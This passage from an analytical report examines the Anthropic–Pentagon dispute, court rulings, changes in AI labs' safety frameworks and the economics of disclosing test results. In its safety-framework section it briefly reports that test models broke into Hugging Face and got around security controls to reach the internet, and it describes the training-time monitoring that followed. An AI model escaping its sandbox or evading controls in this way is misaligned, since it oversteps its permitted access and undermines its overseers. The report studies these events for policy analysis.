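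The legal position could change again because Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The petition was still undecided on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. A rehearing would ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force unless the court suspended it.

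The government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal against a temporary order usually becomes moot once the judge issues a final one, so the government would need a separate appeal to overturn the August decision.

### What the rulings mean for the next firm

Under Lin's ruling, a company that refuses a contract term and publicly explains why risks losing the contract but should not lose its other business. The government may choose another supplier, but it may not punish the company for criticizing the government. This protection is less secure than it sounds. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when Lin asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

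The D.C. Circuit's ruling protects a lab's safety advocacy much better than the restrictions it puts in contracts. Judge Katsas wrote that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. A lab can therefore campaign for limits on autonomous weapons, but if it writes those limits into a contract, the Pentagon may be able to exclude it from the whole military supply chain. This rewards labs for making promises that require no sacrifice.

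CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA represents technology companies and supported Anthropic in court, so it is not a neutral source. But other suppliers also sell software to the government under terms of use, and the majority's reasoning on free speech is not specific to AI.

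The ruling also removes the apparent advantage of keeping a restriction private. In the earlier example of a cheap restriction, a firm came out 3 units ahead by doing so, because only publicity carried a 40% chance of losing 100. If the refusal itself carries that risk, the firm loses 37 by refusing privately and 2 by refusing publicly, so it would do best to drop the restriction. If it kept the restriction anyway, perhaps on principle, it would have good reason to publicize it and gain the reputational benefit. The D.C. Circuit's view of the dispute therefore implies that firms will keep fewer restrictions but won't necessarily be quieter about them, while Lin's implies that firms will keep some restrictions and stop talking about them.

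A lab could avoid the problem by not selling to the Pentagon, and even Thayer accepts that it has the right to refuse. The lab would then have much less to lose from an exclusion, but it would give up the revenue. It would also give up any say in how the military uses AI, since the Pentagon would buy from labs with fewer limits. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

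### What Anthropic lost and gained

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". These figures, which courts and journalists have often repeated, are forecasts of what would happen if the company could do no business with federal agencies or military contractors. That was the government's policy for only four weeks, from February 27 until Lin blocked it on March 26.

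| | What Anthropic feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Military contractors | Loss of half or more of this revenue | Many looked for ways to stop relying on Claude; the Pentagon's exclusion remains |
| Other federal agencies | A permanent ban | Several cut off access within days; Lin blocked the ban in March |
| Private customers | Lasting damage to its reputation | More than 100 business customers asked about the risks of dealing with it |
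| Total revenue in 2026 | Billions of dollars lower | Revenue was growing in the spring, according to reports the government cited |

The Pentagon agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year if spread evenly. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the agreement accounted for no more than 5% of the feared loss. Most of the rest would have come from other customers who had to choose between Anthropic and the government, or who did not want to be associated with a company the president had denounced.

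In the clearest documented loss, a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense. Trade associations told the court that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, but they gave no total. Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic's own government contracts were canceled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon canceled them, while the government's lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

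The government also pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the ban. Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked most of the measures. Demand for AI was also growing quickly, so Anthropic's revenue could have risen even if the dispute had cost it a great deal. A fair estimate of the dispute's effect would compare Anthropic's sales with those of similar labs and separate customers that do business with the government from those that don't.

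The four weeks before Lin's order are the best period to look for gains. If people admired Anthropic's refusal enough to become customers, downloads of the Claude app should have risen more than downloads of rival apps. Job applications might have risen too. But even a large jump in downloads could be worth little if most of the new users did not pay or soon left, and it would not replace the business of a large military contractor. Amodei's remarks about recruitment concerned the company's record in general, not the effects of this dispute.

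Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, from groups including 149 former judges, retired senior officers and Catholic theologians. Thayer's was the only brief supporting the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic, in their personal capacities. This suggests that Anthropic's stand impressed people it might want to hire, though signing a brief doesn't show that they would change jobs.

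Quick legal action kept the penalty much smaller than it might have been. Anthropic sued on March 9, ten days after the ban, and got its temporary order 17 days later. A lab with less money, or with most of its sales in defense, might have lost its main customers before a judge could act. The D.C. Circuit was also less sympathetic to financial losses than Lin was. When it declined to suspend the exclusion in April, it referred to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

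Anthropic also had a product the government wanted. On April 7 it announced a plan to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and ten days later Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together. News reports around then indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adopting an Anthropic model while another was removing Claude.

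This continued use shows that the government still needed Anthropic, but not that the company recovered its lost sales. Anthropic had committed substantial resources to the cybersecurity work without charging national security customers. Its advantage was mainly bargaining power, which a lab with an easily replaceable model would not have had.

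## How labs' safety frameworks and usage limits changed

The leading labs had begun to loosen both their safety frameworks and their limits on military use long before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses of its models in January 2024. By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each allowed themselves to lower their safeguards if rivals did not match them. The labs also added new tests and reports over the same years, so whether their commitments weakened overall depends largely on how much weight one gives to the few promises that could have stopped a release.

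### What five labs promised

| Lab | First framework | Main promise | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level of capability | Dropped the promise to pause in February 2026 and added regular risk reports |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Release no model rated above "medium" risk after safeguards | Stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025; began another rewrite in August 2026 |
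| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Test for critical capabilities and prepare safeguards for them | Added security levels in February 2025, then manipulation and resistance to shutdown in September 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Stop developing a model if it poses a critical risk that Meta cannot reduce | Issued an updated framework in April 2026 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Publish a final version within three months | Published it in August 2025, about three months late |

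OpenAI has tightened some restrictions and loosened others. Its 2023 framework required every advanced model to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, autonomy and persuasion. The 2025 version dropped persuasion because OpenAI had decided to concentrate on the worst outcomes. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had turned mandatory testing for disinformation into a voluntary consideration. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures people by the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Few disinformation campaigns would meet that standard, although OpenAI said that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

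The next rewrite followed an accident in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. OpenAI also found early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes both events. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company concluded that a framework mostly written in 2023 no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for success) and put its largest training run on hold.

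In September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said a model at this level required stronger safeguards. Lotz reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month because another internal model had got around security controls and reached the internet. By the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

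OpenAI was adding safeguards in the months after Anthropic was punished. It may have been cutting back elsewhere, since the Financial Times reported that it had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

xAI's framework is a reminder that a precise promise can still be a weak one. The company set a numerical limit on dishonesty, which is easy for outsiders to check. But the limit was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to do so.

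### Clauses that let a lab relax if its rivals do

Anthropic's safety policy included an exception for careless rivals from the start, and the October 2024 version made it much broader. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

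Google DeepMind added a broader condition in February 2025, saying that its own adoption of the safeguards it recommended for the whole industry might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

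Meta's 2025 framework contains a less obvious version of the same exception. A model reaches the highest risk levels only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model would not reach them if a rival had already released one that could do the same damage.

These clauses could let one careless lab weaken safeguards across the industry. Suppose three labs have safeguards that score 80 on some scale, and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. Each of the first three could drop to 45 and still truthfully say it was safer than the fourth. Safeguards would then have weakened without any government punishing a lab. On the other hand, a lab with no such clause might have to choose between breaking its promise and losing its position to the careless rival. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment would at least let outsiders know about it.

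All these clauses predate the Pentagon dispute, and they address competitive disadvantage rather than retaliation. If OpenAI lost a contract because a customer disliked its safeguards, for example, it could not invoke its clause unless a rival had released a high-risk system.

### How outsiders score the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. It assesses 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

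Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The biggest gap was in governance, where the best existing practices would have scored 75% but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. More than half scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75%.

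The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, while AI labs are trying to prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared. Stelling and colleagues also scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and other assessors might have judged the same passages differently. But one finding depends little on the scoring. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" when they discussed major steps such as a pause, which lets them avoid pausing without withdrawing a commitment.

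The study, published in 2025, also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, which is further evidence that erosion began before the Pentagon's ultimatum. Researchers could score the current frameworks against the same 65 criteria, using the study's results as a baseline, to see whether the labs that sell most to the government have weakened their commitments more than the rest.

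A second study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used public disclosures to score 16 companies' conduct against the promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero, which implies that the other five averaged about 54%.

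A company that scored zero in this study had disclosed nothing that earned credit, though it may still have had security measures. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defenses from thieves, but they had made the promise to the public, and the public had no way to tell whether most of them were keeping it.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the last before the rewrite, allowed the company to deploy a new model if either the model was far enough from the next danger threshold or the stronger safeguards for that threshold were already in place.

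The company had revised the policy three times by then, and each revision loosened or narrowed something:

| Version | Looser or narrower | Stricter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Ability to self-replicate no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically; wider exception for careless rivals | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; new reports on capabilities and safeguards |
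| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for helping states' weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; stronger security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Risk reports every three to six months; public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Fewer employees must receive unredacted risk reports | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside review; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report |

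In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard to a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. It explained that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to get around a public model's safeguards than to steal the model. That is plausible, but the change also made the company's commitment easier to keep just as it took effect.

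Anthropic gave three reasons for the much larger change in February 2026. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

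The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". When Anthropic wrote the original policy, it hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, governments would recognize the dangers and help impose safeguards on everyone. The third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher requirements to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

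Anthropic called the difficulty a collective action problem, but acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones do not, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because it expected the policy to put it at a competitive disadvantage, before this had happened.

Version 3.0 replaced the general promise to pause with three commitments about competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

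- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

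None of these requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is worried about and may also be the most likely one. Amodei wrote in November that commercial competition driving a "race to the bottom" is "very real", although he thinks good examples can counteract it.

### Critics and later revisions

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's new policy. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. They argued that if the real problem was collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

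Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards, and its risk reports had to cover some models that it used only internally. The old promise had also been weaker than many people believed, since the exception for careless rivals was in a footnote. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they concluded that admitting this was better than keeping a promise on paper that the company would not follow. This is a fair defense of the rewrite, but it also implies criticism of Anthropic for letting people think for years that the promise was firm.

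Another argument for the change is that the old policy discouraged candor. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Later events give this argument some support. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It might have said the same under the old policy, but doing so would have had more serious consequences for the company.

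The revisions since February make it harder to say whether the thresholds have become stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, contains a rewritten threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In February, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. It now covers AI that can substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is probably harder for a model to do. But the threshold now includes catastrophes comparable to COVID-19, while the February text referred to ones far worse.

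Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for AI research in July, deciding that it would not be met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed steady. The company announced a few months later that it had met the threshold anyway.

Anthropic's current policy says that the company "would strongly consider" pausing even where its commitments about competitors do not apply. In November, nine months after giving up its promise to restrain itself, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. It also introduced a 14-day waiting period before using any newly trained frontier model for research on improving later ones. But Anthropic now decides when to stop, so outsiders could not accuse it of breaking a promise if it started training on schedule next time.

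Anthropic has also partly answered the complaint about regulation. It planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and Amodei proposed a federal law with speed limits in his November essay. Nolan reports that a coalition of other critics, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on self-improving AI.

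### The promise Anthropic dropped and the limits it kept

On the day of the ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the government had not attacked, and gave competition as its main reason. It then kept the two limits that the government opposed, and the government punished it for that.

This is strong evidence against the simplest view of erosion, in which firms give up the commitments that attract penalties and keep the rest. A lab can weaken a commitment without being penalized for it, and can keep one despite a severe penalty. Because the two commitments differed in other ways, this does not show that competition is generally a stronger force than retaliation.

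The usage limits and the promise to pause differed most in how much they could hurt the company. The two usage limits covered a small number of uses by one customer, though when Anthropic refused to drop them it could not have known how far the government would go. The promise to pause could have stopped the whole company indefinitely while its rivals carried on. In the earlier formula, C was small and fairly predictable for the usage limits but potentially enormous for the pause. A company might well accept a 50% chance of losing its defense business before it accepted a 5% chance of falling too far behind its rivals to compete.

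The commitments also differed in how visible abandoning them would have been. Newspapers were covering the contract dispute by the deadline, so if Anthropic had signed, the public would have known why. The promise to pause was in a long policy document with a footnote that already allowed exceptions, and Anthropic could change it while adding new reports and goals that critics welcomed.

Anthropic attributed version 3.0 to the political climate as well as to competition. The promise to pause had made more sense when the company expected governments to impose similar rules on its rivals. As that prospect faded, T, the expected benefit from influencing regulation, fell, and a lab that paused was more likely to be pausing alone. The government may therefore have contributed to the loss of the promise without punishing anyone, by making it clear that regulation was not coming soon, and a study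 of retaliation alone would miss that effect.

### What safeguards cost

Labs often say that safety measures slow them down or reduce sales, but they seldom give figures. The Chinese lab Moonshot gave one in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from its new model's training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the safeguard reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

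Moonshot's figure measures the loss of an ability the company was trying to reduce, not the loss of sales. Lost sales would depend on how many customers wanted the model for legitimate security work and whether they could get a better one elsewhere. The safeguard had limits, since a model that scores 81% is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. But the result shows that a lab can weaken one dangerous skill and still release a far more capable model.

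After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began to monitor its most capable models continuously during training, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. It had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI would have to do about 17% less of the work it monitors.

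Anthropic mainly loses time from its November delay. Constantin quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lab is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Nolan reports that its share price rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind.

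Every lab that adopts similar safeguards bears these burdens, whether or not anyone retaliates against it. The burdens are large enough to explain why labs want exceptions in case rivals are careless. But Moonshot, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to accept them in the same year that the US government punished Anthropic over its usage limits.

### What rival labs accepted from the Pentagon

The best place to look for a chilling effect is in the terms on which other labs sell to the military, because Anthropic was punished over the same kind of term. Three of them had relaxed their policies on military use well before 2026:

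- OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons.
- Meta opened its Llama models to American defense and intelligence agencies in November 2024, despite a general ban on military uses in its license terms.
- Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, in February 2025. DeepMind published its revised safety framework on the same day.

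The prospect of military business is a more likely explanation for these changes than Anthropic's punishment, which cannot have caused any of them. In July 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI received Pentagon agreements like Anthropic's, worth up to $200 million each.

xAI was also quick to accept the government's new terms. In February 2026, shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, it reportedly agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for any lawful purpose. At least one lab, then, did not need to see a rival punished before it agreed.

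When OpenAI announced its own deal just after the ban on Anthropic, it said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it shared the objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI that directs autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed all lawful uses. It barred the AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so the limit could change if the department changed its policy. OpenAI said it would also rely on technical controls, running the models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety systems in place and involving employees with security clearances.

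Many users and some employees criticized the deal, and OpenAI renegotiated it within days. Under the new text, the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI thus got a written limit similar to one of Anthropic's, after Anthropic had been punished. Criticism from customers and staff apparently led OpenAI to ask for more, even though fear of the government should have discouraged it.

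The department's willingness to agree also suggests that it objected less to what Anthropic's limits covered than to a supplier setting them against its wishes. OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy and avoided a public fight with the department. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed the use.

Google reached its own agreement for classified work in April 2026. The Information reported that the agreement allowed "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly stated that the AI system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with several other suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, covering its classified networks.

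After February 2026, labs accepted weaker limits on military uses than Anthropic had insisted on, while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against hacking and Anthropic kept its protections against biological weapons. Retaliation against Anthropic could have produced this pattern, but a simpler explanation also fits. Under Hegseth's January order, a lab that wanted to sell to the Pentagon would have had to accept an "any lawful use" term even if nobody had punished Anthropic. The labs were also competing for the work that Anthropic stood to lose.

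Google's case is the most informative because the company signed after seeing the full penalty and having time to consider it. If its negotiators had been asking for a veto in January and dropped the request after March, that would be good evidence of a chilling effect. If they had never asked for one, Google's decision in 2025 to withdraw its pledge would explain the terms better. Contract drafts from before and after the ban could settle the question, but neither Google nor the Pentagon has published them.

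## Why penalizing bad news makes firms say less and test less

Outsiders often can't test new models for dangerous capabilities themselves, so they rely on labs to run the tests and publish the results. Economists have studied similar situations since around 1980, mostly ones where sellers know more than buyers about a product's quality. They began with the optimistic result that, under the right conditions, firms reveal even bad news without any law requiring it.

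### Why silence can look like a confession

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the result with boxes of apples. Suppose buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can keep quiet or be vague, but can't lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Milgrom (1979), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise concluded that any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable to the product.

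Economists call this process unraveling, because the best firms stop keeping quiet first, followed by each group below them. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they all keep quiet, buyers value each at the average, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing. The remaining firms average 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too, and so on until only the worst firm has nothing to gain. For an AI lab, quality would be how safe its model looks in tests, and the buyers could be customers, investors or officials.

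Unraveling depends on strong assumptions, including that firms know their own quality and can't lie about it, and that buyers can check claims for free and are suspicious of silence. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions and describes markets where some of them fail. Restaurants, for example, usually haven't posted their hygiene scores until regulators required it. Cigarette makers were reluctant to discuss long-term harm even if their own brands were less harmful than others, because the news could reduce demand for all cigarettes. Similarly, a lab might hesitate to disclose evidence that its model could help someone build a weapon, because the evidence would suggest that other labs' models could too.

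### What a cost of disclosure does

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops partway if disclosure is costly. In his model, managers disclose information above some threshold of quality and withhold the rest, as Zhu summarizes in the lecture *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015). The cost might be an auditor's fee or the value of the information to competitors. A penalty on every firm that discloses has the same effect.

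The threshold is easy to find when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let c be the cost of disclosure, and suppose that every firm below some quality t keeps quiet. Outsiders then value a silent firm at t/2, the average of that group. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If c is 0.1, the worst 20% of firms keep quiet, and if c is 0.3, the worst 60% do. If c is 0.5 or more, no firm discloses, because even a perfect firm that disclosed would be left with at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and outsiders would assume 0.5 if it kept quiet.

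Raising the penalty c also leads better firms to stay silent, so outsiders' valuation of silent firms rises from 0.1 when c is 0.1 to 0.3 when c is 0.3. This benefits the worst firms, which stay silent and so never incur the penalty.

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on whether it falls on every firm that discloses or only on those with bad news. Suppose only firms with quality below 0.4 face it. Better firms disclose freely, so outsiders know that any silent firm is below 0.4. A penalty of 0.1 still silences the worst 20% of firms, and one of 0.2 silences the worst 40%, but a larger penalty silences no more. If a government punished labs only for alarming results, outsiders couldn't tell the most dangerous models apart, but punishing any lab that discusses danger could silence careful labs too.

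### When outsiders don't know whether there is anything to report

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the seller might not have counted them, silence no longer proves that the news is bad, so a firm with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news. Ronald Dye developed this idea in 1985. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents it and Verrecchia's as separate explanations of why firms withhold information.

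A small amount of doubt provides a surprising amount of cover. Let u be the chance that a firm has no findings, and assume that it can't prove this. With evenly spread quality and no cost of disclosure, firms that do have findings keep quiet below a threshold of √u/(1 + √u). If u is only 1%, that is 9% of them. If u is 25%, it is a third. The table combines this doubt with a penalty for disclosing:

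| Chance that a firm has no findings | Silent with no penalty | Silent with a penalty of 0.1 | Silent with a penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 1% | 9% | 23% | 61% |
| 25% | 33% | 44% | 70% |

The percentages are shares of the firms that have findings. Firms that outsiders strongly suspect of having findings are the most likely to disclose them, but suspicion matters less as the penalty grows.

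A firm that hasn't tested would like to prove it, since outsiders will otherwise suspect it of hiding something. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that private auditors can't certify ignorance because they can't reliably discover what a firm knows. The state can discover more because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. Labs' safety frameworks can also reduce doubt about whether a lab has tested. A lab that has promised to run a particular test before every release can't easily keep quiet about the result, because outsiders will assume it ran the test.

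### Choosing not to look

So far, chance has determined whether a firm has findings, but a firm can also choose whether to look for them. If it must publish whatever it finds, it may prefer not to know. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. Research on this goes back at least to Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984). According to Bar-Gill and Porat's *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017), Matthews and Postlewaite assumed that testing was free, so firms can have reasons other than expense to avoid it.

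Polinsky and Shavell modeled firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. In a simple version of their model, a product is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. The firm earns 16 if consumers know it is low-risk, 4 if they know it is high-risk, and 9 if they think its risk is average. If the firm must publish its findings, it earns 10 on average if it tests and 9 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to 1 for a test.

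If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and hides bad news. Consumers know this and think less of silent firms. If two-thirds of firms test, half of the silent ones are hiding bad news, and a silent firm earns 6.25. A firm that tests then has an equal chance of earning 16 or 6.25, while one that doesn't test earns 6.25 for certain. Testing therefore raises a firm's expected earnings by about 4.9, nearly five times as much as before. So a firm would pay 3 for the test only if it could hide the result.

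Now suppose somebody fines the firm for publishing bad news. Under voluntary disclosure, the fine changes nothing, because the firm was going to hide the bad news anyway. Under mandatory disclosure, any fine above 2 would make the firm refuse to run the test even for free. A lab that has promised to publish all its results is in much the same position as a firm under mandatory disclosure, so penalties discourage it from testing more than they would a lab that promised nothing.

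Economists differ on whether the extra testing under voluntary disclosure is worth having. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who can keep quiet spend too much on getting information, and that mandatory disclosure is better. In the later model, Polinsky and Shavell found that either rule could be better for society, partly because firms under mandatory disclosure may test too little. Which rule is better depends mainly on how much of a test's benefit goes to the firm that pays for it. When demand is linear, as in the example above, a firm that must publish gets exactly half the benefit. A lab testing for catastrophic risks probably gets a much smaller share, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not its customers or shareholders.

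Bar-Gill and Porat added that a firm often suspects what it will find, which makes the problem worse. In their example, the owner of a house suspects that there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. If owners must disclose what surveyors find, and the main use of a survey is to guide repairs, surveys are done where they are least useful. Owners of sound houses hire surveyors to show buyers that their houses are sound, while owners who suspect water don't, so that buyers will assume their houses are average.

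### A lab's decision to test

Suppose a lab has promised to test a new model for dangerous capabilities and publish the results. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous. The test costs 1. A reassuring result is worth 5 to the lab when published, and an alarming one is worth 10 because the lab can add safeguards before anyone gets hurt. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the earlier formula for when a commitment is worthwhile.

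| The lab's choice | Expected gain with no penalty | Expected gain with a penalty of 20 for a known danger |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | 0 | 0 |
| Test and publish any result | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Test and hide an alarming result, with a 10% chance that it leaks | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The lab has no reason to break its promise unless bad news is penalized, in which case it does best by testing in secret. If it refuses to hide results, it does best by not testing, and then it knows less about its own model than a dishonest lab would. The public might be safer with the dishonest lab, which learns of the danger and can add safeguards.

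The penalty gives a lab even more reason not to test if the lab thinks its model is probably dangerous. If the chance of danger is 70%, testing and publishing is worth 7.5 without the penalty. This is more than it is worth to the first lab, because the test is more likely to find something the lab can fix. With the penalty, testing and publishing is worth −6.5. The penalty therefore discourages testing most when testing is most useful, as in Bar-Gill and Porat's example of the house.

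Penalizing the harm itself, rather than the bad news, could encourage firms to test and disclose. Polinsky and Shavell found that if firms must always compensate customers for harm, they have a reason to learn about risks whether or not they must disclose what they find. If customers can also take precautions, firms gain by disclosing even bad news, because careful customers suffer less harm and firms owe less compensation. Courts could not make a lab pay in full for a large enough catastrophe, so this approach works better for ordinary accidents.

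### Where the models fit labs poorly

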